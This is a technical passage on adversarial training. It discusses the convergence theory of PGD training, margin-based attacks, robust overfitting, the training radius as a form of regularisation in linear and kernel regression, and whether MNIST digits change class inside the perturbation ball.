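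On CIFAR-10 the estimate stayed at its upper limit almost throughout training, and SORA did about as well as N-FGSM. The methods differed more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. At 8/255, with each method's recommended settings, SORA was 35.5% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and N-FGSM was 1.9% accurate. A smaller step size raised N-FGSM's accuracy on PathMNIST to 37% under ten-step PGD, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49% to 40%.

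Teymourian and colleagues attribute much of the collapse to the fixed size of the training perturbations, but their ablation only partly supports this explanation. Removing the random draws barely changed SORA's PGD accuracy on PathMNIST (from 45.6% to 45.4%), while removing the estimate of the best step size reduced it to 17.2%. For this data set, at least, avoiding steps that overshoot the peak seems to matter more than varying them at random.

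### Whether the parameter step reduces the maximum

The parameter step treats the perturbation as fixed, even if the attack has found the true maximum. But the worst perturbation depends on the parameters, so it may change during the step, and a different perturbation could then produce a higher loss than before.

Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives conditions under which this does not matter. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the largest loss in the ball around one example. The set of allowed perturbations must be closed and bounded, as a norm ball is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to θ must exist and vary continuously with both θ and the perturbation. Then the rate at which φ changes as θ moves in a direction h is

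$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^* \in D(\theta)} \; h\cdot\nabla_\theta J(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

where D(θ) contains all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, then φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. A small enough step against this gradient reduces the maximum, provided that the gradient is not zero.

Networks with ReLU units violate the smoothness condition because their loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks make up a set of measure zero, so training will almost never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a version of the theorem for such losses, but it still requires at least one truly optimal perturbation. If the perturbation isn't optimal, the gradient there may be zero even though a better parameter setting exists, and gradient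 descent then stops.

This requirement is the harder one to meet because PGD finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues propose considering a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is also the global one. The theorem then applies to this smaller set, and the parameter step makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found. The step may still leave the loss at the worst perturbation in the full ball unchanged, or even increase it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply to approximate maxima, and relies instead on adversarial training working well in practice.

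Even an attack that always finds an exact maximum would not remove the difficulty, because several perturbations may tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the negative gradient at any one maximiser reduces the worst-case loss φ as long as it is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues refuted this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) with a counterexample in which the step increases φ at every learning rate. Mądry and colleagues had shown that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction. This inference holds for a differentiable function, but φ can have a kink where two perturbations tie, and at a kink it may rise in both directions.

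For example, suppose a model has two parameters and two perturbations tie for the highest loss. The gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters are (1, 2) at the first perturbation and (1, −2) at the second. The attack returns the first perturbation, and training moves the parameters by −t(1, 2) for some small t. The loss at the first perturbation falls by 5t, but the loss at the second, and therefore the maximum, rises by 3t, because (1, 2)·(1, −2) = −3. A step of −t(1, 0) would have reduced both losses by t.

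Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, a method that looks for steps of the latter kind. It computes several adversarial examples for the same input and takes the gradient of the loss at each one. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it then finds the weighted combination of these gradients that gives the steepest descent of the maximum. In the example above, the best weights are one half each, which gives the direction (1, 0).

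Exact ties are rare, but near ties can cause the same problem. If the first loss in the example is larger than the second by κ, the step −t(1, 2) increases the maximum whenever t exceeds κ/3. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found many distant perturbations with almost equal losses. This finding makes PGD's maxima credible, but it also means that near ties are probably common, which makes the simple use of Danskin's theorem less safe.

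Randomness in the attack may compensate for this. If the next run of PGD finds the second perturbation in the example, training moves the parameters by −t(1, −2). After both steps the total movement is −t(2, 0), and both losses are 2t lower than at the start. Steps that individually increase the maximum can therefore reduce it over several updates. A more general argument applies when the loss is convex in the parameters. By the convex form of Danskin's theorem, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses in its proofs, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, meaning the slope of a plane that touches φ and never lies above it. Small steps along negative subgradients approach the minimum even if some of them increase φ. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so this argument gives no guarantee for it.

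In practice the steps usually work. Mądry and colleagues observed a steady fall in the loss on attacked training examples, though they measured it with PGD rather than at the true maximum. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues' method gained robustness faster than PGD training early in training, for networks with smooth units and without batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values over the mini-batch). PGD training still gave better results for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, a result they say current theory cannot explain. The counterexample therefore invalidates a proof that PGD training works, but does not show that it usually fails.

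Training may also lower the loss but still end at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues found that low-capacity networks trained on PGD examples predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training gave accurate classifiers. A larger network reached a lower worst-case loss. How well the min-max problem can be solved therefore depends on the network's capacity as well as the training algorithm.

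### Cross-entropy in place of error

A robust classifier should have a low error rate under attack, but both the attack and the training step use cross-entropy in place of the error rate. In ordinary training this substitution is standard and well supported by theory. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that it does not suit the attacker, whose goal is to cause errors, because a perturbation with high cross-entropy may not cause one.

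Their example has ten classes. Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network still classifies the input correctly, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11 ≈ 2.2. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, so the network is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example.

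The conflict can arise only with three or more classes. With two, the cross-entropy increases with the probability of the wrong class, so the input in the ball that maximises it is an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one.

Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximise the margin instead. For each wrong class j, the attack searches the ball for the input that maximises $f_j - f_y$, the network's score for class j minus that for the true class. It then keeps the input with the largest difference over all wrong classes. If this difference is positive, the input is an adversarial example, and if an exact search finds no positive difference, the ball contains none. The defender still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen input, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

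The paper goes further and claims that the usual method loses all guarantees on robustness. This is too strong if the inner maximum is exact, because the cross-entropy of a misclassified input is still at least ln 2. With E equal to 1 if the ball contains an adversarial example and 0 otherwise, an exact margin attack gives

$$E\,\ln 2 \;\le\; J(\text{margin attack}) \;\le\; \max_{x'} J(\theta, x', y).$$

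Both attacks therefore give an upper limit on the worst-case error. The margin attack gives a tighter limit, so it wastes less of the network's capacity on inputs the network already classifies correctly. But its guarantee also depends on an exact search, and gradient steps on a neural network's margin can end at a local maximum.

Robey and colleagues report the accuracies below for CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at 8/255. BETA is their margin attack, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The best checkpoint is the version of the network that did best on validation data, and the last is the version at the end of training.

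| Training attack | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA and ten-step PGD give almost the same robustness, though BETA has higher clean accuracy. Twenty steps of BETA add about one point of accuracy under APGD. Each BETA step takes more computation than a PGD step, because BETA runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes.

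The choice of objective has a clearer effect on measurement. The best PGD-trained network was 45.9% accurate under 40-step PGD but 43.6% accurate under ten-step BETA, so PGD, which maximises cross-entropy, missed some adversarial examples. On nine strong published networks, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of those from AutoAttack, which runs for longer and uses several restarts. A difference of about two points between attacks can easily be larger than the difference in robust accuracy between two training radii.

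Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, change the attacker's objective in another way, by reflecting the loss function about the origin. The attacker then maximises a lower bound on the error instead of an upper bound. With this change, they prove that the PGD search converges for two-layer networks. If the data are also linearly separable, they can bound the number of steps that the whole training needs. These assumptions are far from image classification with deep networks.

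The defender also faces a difficulty, even with two classes, because a nearly optimal worst-case loss does not guarantee a nearly optimal worst-case error. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, illustrate this with a problem in which the adversary can turn either of two inputs into the other. Suppose the inputs are −1 and +1, equally common, with labels that match their signs. The lowest possible worst-case error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the same class. A model with a score of 0.01 at +1 and −0.01 at −1 has a worst-case logistic loss of about 0.698, very close to the optimum of 0.693, but the adversary can make it wrong on every input.

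Li and Telgarsky propose moving the decision threshold. If the model predicts the positive class whenever its score exceeds −0.02, it always predicts that class and its worst-case error falls to the optimal 50%. They prove that, for two classes and common convex losses, near-optimal worst-case loss implies near-optimal worst-case error once the threshold is well chosen. Convex losses such as cross-entropy can therefore still be used, but a threshold of zero may be wrong for an adversarially trained model.

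### From the training data to new data

A model that solves the min-max problem perfectly on the training set may still do badly on new examples. Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robust classifiers need much more training data than ordinary ones, a view that Robey and colleagues describe as widely held.

Suppose an input has 10,000 features. Each feature has an average of either +1 or −1 for the positive class, and the opposite for the negative class, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. A learner that is not given these signs multiplies each training input by its label (+1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. With a single training example the weights are very noisy, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms, so it misclassifies fewer than one new input in 10,000.

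An adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 can reduce the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, noise raises the average absolute weight to about 4.1, so the adversary can shift the score by about 20,000. The average score in favour of the correct class is only about 10,000, so the learner misclassifies almost every attacked input. With ten examples, the average absolute weight falls to about 1.5 and the adversary's shift to 7,500, and the error under attack drops below 1%. One example is enough for high clean accuracy because the errors in the weights cancel on ordinary inputs, but this learner needs several times as many for high robust accuracy because the adversary can make all those errors shift the score in the same direction.

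Deep networks also become less robust to the same attack on new images than on training images, and this gap grows during adversarial training. Rice and colleagues described this in 2020 and named it robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the test set typically peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem, in which a network resists the training attack but not a stronger one.

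The PGD-trained network of Robey and colleagues had this problem. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.9% at the best checkpoint to 39.5% at the last, while its clean accuracy fell by only half a point. Its accuracy under APGD, however, fell by just 1.7 points. The last checkpoint was also more accurate under APGD than under 40-step PGD, which is surprising because researchers use APGD as a stronger attack.

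With BETA as the training attack, robust accuracy hardly changed between the two checkpoints. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using cross-entropy for the attack. Their experiments support a link, since changing the attacker's objective removed most of the fall in robust accuracy. But they cover one architecture on one data set, and they do not separate the effect of the new objective from that of searching once per wrong class. A shortage of data could still contribute, because an attack that is harder to fit may only delay the overfitting.

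Early stopping is a simpler remedy that works with the standard attack. The best checkpoints of the PGD-trained and ten-step BETA-trained networks were equally robust under APGD. Li and Telgarsky report that Rice and colleagues found early stopping could match many of the improvements to adversarial training made since PGD. Developers need to choose the stopping point by the error on attacked validation data, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

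Li and Telgarsky also give early stopping some theoretical support. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and stop training before the weights have moved far from their random starting values. They prove that, with suitable settings and enough data, adversarial training then comes arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case test loss that any classifier could achieve. With the right threshold, it also comes arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case error. The result allows noisy labels and general perturbation sets, but it assumes an attack that always finds the exact maximum and covers only the early phase of training, before robust overfitting begins. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss has a term that grows with the ℓ2 size of the perturbations, so a larger ball can weaken the guarantee for the same amount of data.

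Adversarial training therefore aims to solve the min-max problem, but does so only approximately. It reduces the cross-entropy at the inputs that a particular attack finds around a finite set of examples. With a many-step attack, a large network and early stopping, this produces substantial robustness to the attacks that researchers have tried. With a one-step attack, the approximation is most reliable when ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear across the ball.

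## The radius as a strength of regularisation

For a linear model, the worst input in a norm ball has an exact formula, so training needs no approximate attack. Linear regression therefore shows how ε affects a fitted model without the complications of the previous section. The radius acts much like a penalty weight, which statisticians choose to control how strongly a method discourages large coefficients.

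### The exact worst case

Suppose a model predicts w·x for a target y, with residual r = y − w·x. A perturbation Δ of the input changes the residual to r − w·Δ. Over a ball of radius ε, w·Δ takes every value from −ε‖w‖\* to ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. The adversary does most damage at whichever end pushes the residual further from zero, so

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\big(y - w\cdot(x+\Delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - w\cdot x| + \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

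Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, base their analysis on this formula. Multiplied out, the right-hand side is

$$r^2 + 2\epsilon\,|r|\,\|w\|_* + \epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error, and the other two penalise large weights. With the ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Lasso, a standard regression method, adds λ times this sum to the mean squared error, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. With the ℓ2 ball, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. Ridge regression adds λ times the square of this length, which shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them zero. Neither method has a counterpart to the middle term, which contains |r| and so penalises large weights more on examples that the model fits badly.

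Classification works the same way. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the loss is a convex, decreasing function h of the margin y(w·x), the adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖\*, and the worst-case loss is h(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\*). FGSM finds this worst case exactly for the ℓ∞ ball, so the extra steps of PGD are unnecessary, as Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*.

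### One feature and two examples

Take a training set of two points, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = 2 with y = 2, and a model with a single weight w, the slope. A slope of 1 fits both points exactly. For slopes between 0 and 1, the sum of the two worst-case losses is

$$(1 - w + \epsilon w)^2 + (2 - 2w + \epsilon w)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (10 − 6ε)/(4ε² − 12ε + 10), which applies when ε is between 1.5 and 5/3. Below that range the best slope is 1, and above it the best slope is 0.

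| Radius ε | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.55 | 0.69 |
| 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 1.65 | 0.09 |
| 5/3 and above | 0 |

The model's slope stays at 1 as ε rises from 0 to 1.5, then falls to 0 by ε = 1.67. Someone who tried only radii of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 would see slopes of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and might conclude that no radius gives a slope in between.

The flat stretch arises because lowering the slope by a small amount t changes both the residuals and the adversary's contribution in proportion to t. The two residuals grow from zero to t and 2t, an average of 1.5t, while the adversary's contribution ε|w| falls by εt on each example. Lowering the slope therefore reduces the total loss only if ε exceeds 1.5. On the same data, lasso and ridge use the squared residuals t² and 4t², which are negligible compared with t when t is small, so even a tiny penalty moves the slope. The lasso slope is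 1 − λ/5 until it reaches zero at λ = 5, and the ridge slope is 1/(1 + 0.4λ), which never reaches zero.

The slope can have a flat stretch even without an exact fit to all the data. If the targets are 1.2 and 1.8, ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.96. Adversarial training lowers it to 0.90 by ε ≈ 0.19, where the line passes through the second example. The slope stays at 0.90 until ε ≈ 1.45, then falls, reaching zero at ε = 1.6. I expect the path to be smoother with many noisy examples, because fitting any one of them exactly matters less.

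### Lasso and support vector machines as robust problems

Statisticians knew of links between penalties and worst cases before adversarial training existed. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, consider an adversary who alters the table of training inputs, with one row per example and one column per feature. The adversary may change column i by a vector of Euclidean length at most cᵢ. The worst case is then

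$$\|y - Xw\|_2 + \sum_i c_i |w_i| ,$$

where X is the table and y the vector of targets. To reach it, the adversary moves every column along the direction of the residual vector, with signs that make all the changes add up. If the adversary instead has one budget for the sum of all squared changes, the penalty becomes the Euclidean length of w. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this second case as a robust reading of Tikhonov regularisation, the general form of ridge regression.

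The formula contains the length of the residual vector rather than its square, so it is the objective of square-root lasso, a variant of lasso. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, calls the two forms essentially equivalent, and Xu and colleagues note that they coincide after a change of penalty weight. That change can matter a great deal for tuning, because two methods that share a family of solutions can still respond very differently to their settings. On the two-point data, the square-root objective is √5·|1 − w| + c|w|, so the slope stays at 1 until c = √5 ≈ 2.24 and then jumps to 0. Ordinary lasso passes through every slope in between as λ rises.

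Adversarial training limits the change to each row, since each example has its own ball, whereas the lasso result limits the change to each column. How the perturbation is limited also matters for support vector machines, classifiers that use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that the usual machine with a norm penalty solves a robust problem in which the adversary has a total budget c for all the examples together. The result requires data that no linear classifier can separate. At least one example is then on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises at its full rate, and the adversary can use the whole budget on that example, which adds exactly c‖w‖\* to the total loss.

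Adversarial training lets the adversary perturb every example by the full radius at once, which Xu and colleagues call overly conservative. With 1,000 examples and a radius of 0.1, the sizes of the perturbations can add up to 100, whereas a shared budget would limit that total to 0.1. The objection is reasonable if the perturbations represent measurement noise, which rarely pushes every example in the most harmful direction. It is weaker if they represent an attacker, who can alter every input that the finished model receives.

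### Between an exact fit and no fit

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that the two ends of the worked example occur in general. The first result concerns models with more features than examples, whose training inputs are linearly independent. Many choices of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest dual norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Adversarial training returns this solution for every radius up to

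$$\bar\epsilon = \frac{1}{n\,\max_i|\alpha_i|} ,$$

where n is the number of examples and α is the vector that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. The number αᵢ measures how fast the norm of the interpolator changes as the i-th target changes. Missing that target by a small t raises the average absolute residual by t/n and can lower the adversary's contribution by ε|αᵢ|t. The threshold is the radius at which this exchange first breaks even for some example. The two-point data have fewer features than examples, so the theorem does not cover them, but the reason for the flat stretch is the same.

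Ridge regression approaches the interpolator only as λ goes to zero. With adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues instead observed an abrupt change at the predicted threshold, including in simulated data with 60 examples and 200 features. In an experiment with 60 examples, the threshold rose as they added features, so a radius that shrinks the weights of a small model may have no effect on a larger one.

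The second result holds for any number of features. Training returns zero weights exactly when

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1} ,$$

where the norm in the numerator is the one that defines the ball. For the two-point data, the ratio is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/(1 + 2) = 5/3, as found above. The interval between the thresholds can be narrow or even vanish. With one example, a target of 1 and an input of Euclidean length 1, both thresholds equal 1 and the model jumps from a perfect fit to nothing.

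Between the thresholds, ℓ∞ training resembles lasso and ℓ2 training resembles ridge regression. On medical data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, the lasso and ℓ∞ solutions were almost indistinguishable as the penalty varied. The expanded formula helps to explain why. If the features are symmetric around zero, the effects of the residuals' signs roughly cancel, and ℓ∞ training solves approximately a lasso problem with

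$$\lambda \approx 2\epsilon \times \big(\text{mean absolute residual} + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big) .$$

The quantity in brackets is the average error under attack, so a fixed radius corresponds to a heavier lasso penalty when the data are noisier.

### A radius that does not depend on the noise

This automatic adjustment is useful when the noise level is unknown. Suppose the targets follow y = Xw₀ + e, where w₀ is the true weights and e is random noise with standard deviation σ. Lasso needs a large enough penalty λ to avoid fitting the noise. A standard theorem bounds its prediction error if λ exceeds 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n. Doubling the noise doubles this threshold, so the user has to know σ, estimate it, or try many values of λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

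For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar bound if ε exceeds

$$\frac{3\,\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{\|e\|_1} .$$

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. With p features whose values are at most M in size, a suitable lasso penalty is proportional to Mσ√(log p / n), and a suitable radius to M√(log p / n). Both give an error bound of the same order, but the radius can be set without knowing the noise level σ. Square-root lasso also has this advantage. The bound is on prediction error at the unaltered training inputs, so it describes accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

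The 2025 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues turns the theorem into a default rule for ℓ∞ training:

1. Draw a vector e of n standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Compute ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁.
3. Repeat many times, and take the 95th percentile of the results as ε.

The rule replaces the targets with pure noise and chooses a radius large enough that all the fitted weights are zero 95% of the time. It omits the theorem's factor of 3 because smaller radii worked better in practice. The denominator must be the sum of absolute values, as in the paper's main text. A formula in the appendix omits the subscript on the norm, and reading it as the Euclidean length would make the radius about 18 times too large with 500 examples.

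For the two-point data, the default is about 1.89. This is above 5/3, so the fitted slope is zero even though the points lie exactly on a line. That result is understandable because two examples are too few to rule out chance, and pure noise gives a ratio of 5/3 or more in about 19% of draws.

On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, the default radius gave an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.38 for lasso with cross-validation. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean.) The interquartile ranges overlap heavily, at 0.27 to 0.46 and 0.27 to 0.41 respectively. Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked both methods at a radius of 0.2 on seven smaller data sets. Adversarial training had the higher R² on all seven, by margins ranging from 0.03 on diamond prices to 0.55 on the ages of abalone.

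### Kernel methods

A kernel method fits a non-linear function f by mapping each input to a long, possibly infinite, list of features and fitting a linear model to them. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary perturb the features instead of the input. The dual-norm formula still applies, so the worst-case loss is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ measures the size and roughness of the function. This loss is also an upper bound on the worst-case loss over a set of input perturbations, whose size depends on the kernel.

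As in the linear case, the default radius needs no estimate of the noise. With ε proportional to 1/√n, the bound on the prediction error is proportional to σ‖f₀‖/√n, where f₀ is the true function. Kernel ridge regression can match this only if its penalty is set using the ratio σ/‖f₀‖. Otherwise, its bound is proportional to (σ² + ‖f₀‖²)/√n, which is about ten times as large when σ is ten times ‖f₀‖.

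The abalone data show how the choice of radius depends on its purpose. The table gives R² on test data.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Perturbed features, default ε | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Perturbed features, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Perturbed features, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
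| Perturbed inputs, ℓ∞ ball | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius matches cross-validated ridge regression on clean data and is more robust. The larger radius of 0.1 gives the best result under the ℓ∞ attack but lowers the clean R² by a third. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend a radius that shrinks as 1/√n for clean data and one proportional to the test radius for attacked data. The poor result for perturbed inputs is harder to interpret. They give that model's training radius as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table, and suggest that its optimisation problem may be harder to solve.

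### More data and the two kinds of error

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) calculate how error on clean and attacked inputs changes with the training radius. They assume independent Gaussian features and ℓ2 attacks, and let the number of examples n and the number of features p grow together at a fixed ratio.

Small and moderate radii reduce the clean error when n/p is below 1, and the reduction is steeper as the ratio approaches 1. Least squares has too little data here and fits much of the noise, so shrinking the weights helps. The benefit weakens when the ratio is above 1. At ten examples per feature, the clean error is almost level near ε = 0 and soon begins to rise as ε grows. A radius that improves prediction on a small data set can therefore harm it on a large one.

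The radius also affects the model size at which error peaks. Without adversarial training, the clean error of least squares peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples, then falls as more features are added, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues find that a larger radius moves the peak towards models with more features per example.

The two errors conflict even with unlimited data. In this setting, the weights with the lowest attacked error are the true weights scaled down. Suppose the true weights contribute as much variance as the noise, and the attack can shift the true model's prediction by half the noise's standard deviation. Javanmard and colleagues' formulas then give the following values, in units of the noise variance.

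| Weights | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 52% of the true weights | 1.23 | 1.76 |

No estimator can improve on the attacked error in the second row, with any amount of data. As n/p grows, adversarial training can reach any of the best possible trade-offs between clean and attacked error, using a different training radius for each. The radius that gives the lowest attacked error approaches the test radius, while the one that gives the lowest clean error approaches zero.

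### How fast the radius should shrink

A radius meant to allow for sampling error should shrink as the sample grows, and distributionally robust optimisation offers a way to work out how fast. In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) prove that square-root lasso minimises the worst-case squared error over all distributions within a Wasserstein ball around the training data. The penalty weight is λ = √δ, where δ is the limit on how far the adversary can shift the distribution, measured in squared distance, so λ is itself a radius.

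An older method chooses a radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. In p dimensions, this radius shrinks only as n^(−1/p), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data with ten features and about 10^30 times as much with a hundred. Blanchet and colleagues instead choose the smallest ball that contains, with a stated confidence, at least one distribution, not necessarily the true one, for which the true weights are optimal. The resulting λ shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

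For many features, under standard regularity conditions, they give

$$\lambda = \frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a/2p)}{\sqrt n} ,$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and 1 − a is the confidence level. With 100 features, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, λ is about 0.096. In their experiments, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation without the repeated fitting. But the argument applies only to sampling error. An attacker's power to alter an image does not decline because the defender has collected more images.

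### How far this reaches for deep networks

In a deep network, the nearest equivalent to a linear model's weight vector is the input gradient of the loss, g. To first order, as in one-step training, the worst perturbation adds ε‖g‖\* to a smooth loss. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, measured in the dual norm, the error of this approximation is at most Lε²/2, so the approximation is reliable when ε is much smaller than 2‖g‖\*/L. The radius again multiplies a penalty, but here the penalty is the dual norm of the gradient at each example, so it varies between examples.

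The approximation can fail even for a linear model. In linear regression, it includes the term 2ε|r|‖w‖\* but leaves out ε²‖w‖\*². In the two-point example, both residuals are zero at a slope of 1, so the gradient penalty is zero too. Training on the approximation would keep the slope at 1 for every radius, whereas training on the exact worst-case loss reduces it to zero once ε reaches 5/3.

Well-fitted examples cause the same problem in classification. Suppose a logistic classifier has a margin of 5 on an example and the adversary can lower the margin by 5. The loss before the attack is 0.007, and the approximation predicts that it will rise to 0.040, but the attack brings the margin to zero, where the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A network that classifies most of its training images with high confidence has small gradients at most of them, so a small gradient penalty at those images is poor evidence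 that the ball contains no adversarial example.

At larger radii, the maximum loss depends on the shape of the loss function throughout the ball. Ribeiro and colleagues present their kernel method as a possible source of ideas for neural networks rather than a method for training them. The thresholds and default radii above rely on the dual-norm formula, so they do not give a value of ε for a deep network.

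## The radius as a description of the threat

If the ball of allowed perturbations represents the changes that ought not to alter the answer, its radius can't be chosen as freely as a penalty weight, which a statistician can set to whatever value predicts best. A network that changes its answer inside the ball has then made a mistake. Mądry and colleagues take this view when they choose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images.

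The test radius therefore defines what robust accuracy measures. Robust accuracy cannot fall as the test radius shrinks, and at a radius of zero it equals clean accuracy, so a developer who chose the test radius to maximise robust accuracy would choose zero. The developer can still tune the training radius, as long as they compare the resulting networks at one fixed test radius. The training radius need not even be small enough to preserve the labels, since virtual adversarial training can give its best clean accuracy at a radius that leaves images heavily corrupted.

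This view of the test radius assumes that every input in the ball has the same correct label as the original, and that the ball resembles the set of inputs an attacker can produce.

### Distances between classes

If two images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them overlap, and no classifier can classify every point in both correctly. Mądry and colleagues used an extreme case of this overlap to criticise Shaham and colleagues' reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. They pointed out that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

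Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images from different classes are in four datasets. For each training image and each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these ℓ∞ distances for the training images and for the test images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last column is half the smaller of the two, which is the largest radius at which no measured pair of images has overlapping balls.

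| Data set | Radius used by Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest radius without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

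SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet consists of photographs from some ImageNet classes. The distances exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images in both datasets. Every radius in the table is well below the point of overlap. The radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST is also below it, but 0.4 is not.

Yang and colleagues prove that if all inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at radius ε. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An adversary who moves an input by at most ε leaves it within ε of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least ε from every other class. Its own class is therefore still the nearest, or tied for nearest if both distances are exactly ε.

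Building this classifier would require knowing every possible input of every class. With only a sample, the training image nearest to a new photograph may belong to the wrong class, even if that training image is much more than 2ε away. The measurements also cover only collected images, whereas an attacker makes new ones. Even if no handwritten 5 in MNIST lies within 0.3 of a particular 3, some image within 0.3 of that 3 may look like a 5 to anyone who sees it.

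### Digits that change class inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for such images. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used that training digit to guide a change of at most ε per pixel. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

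At ε = 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. All of them agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

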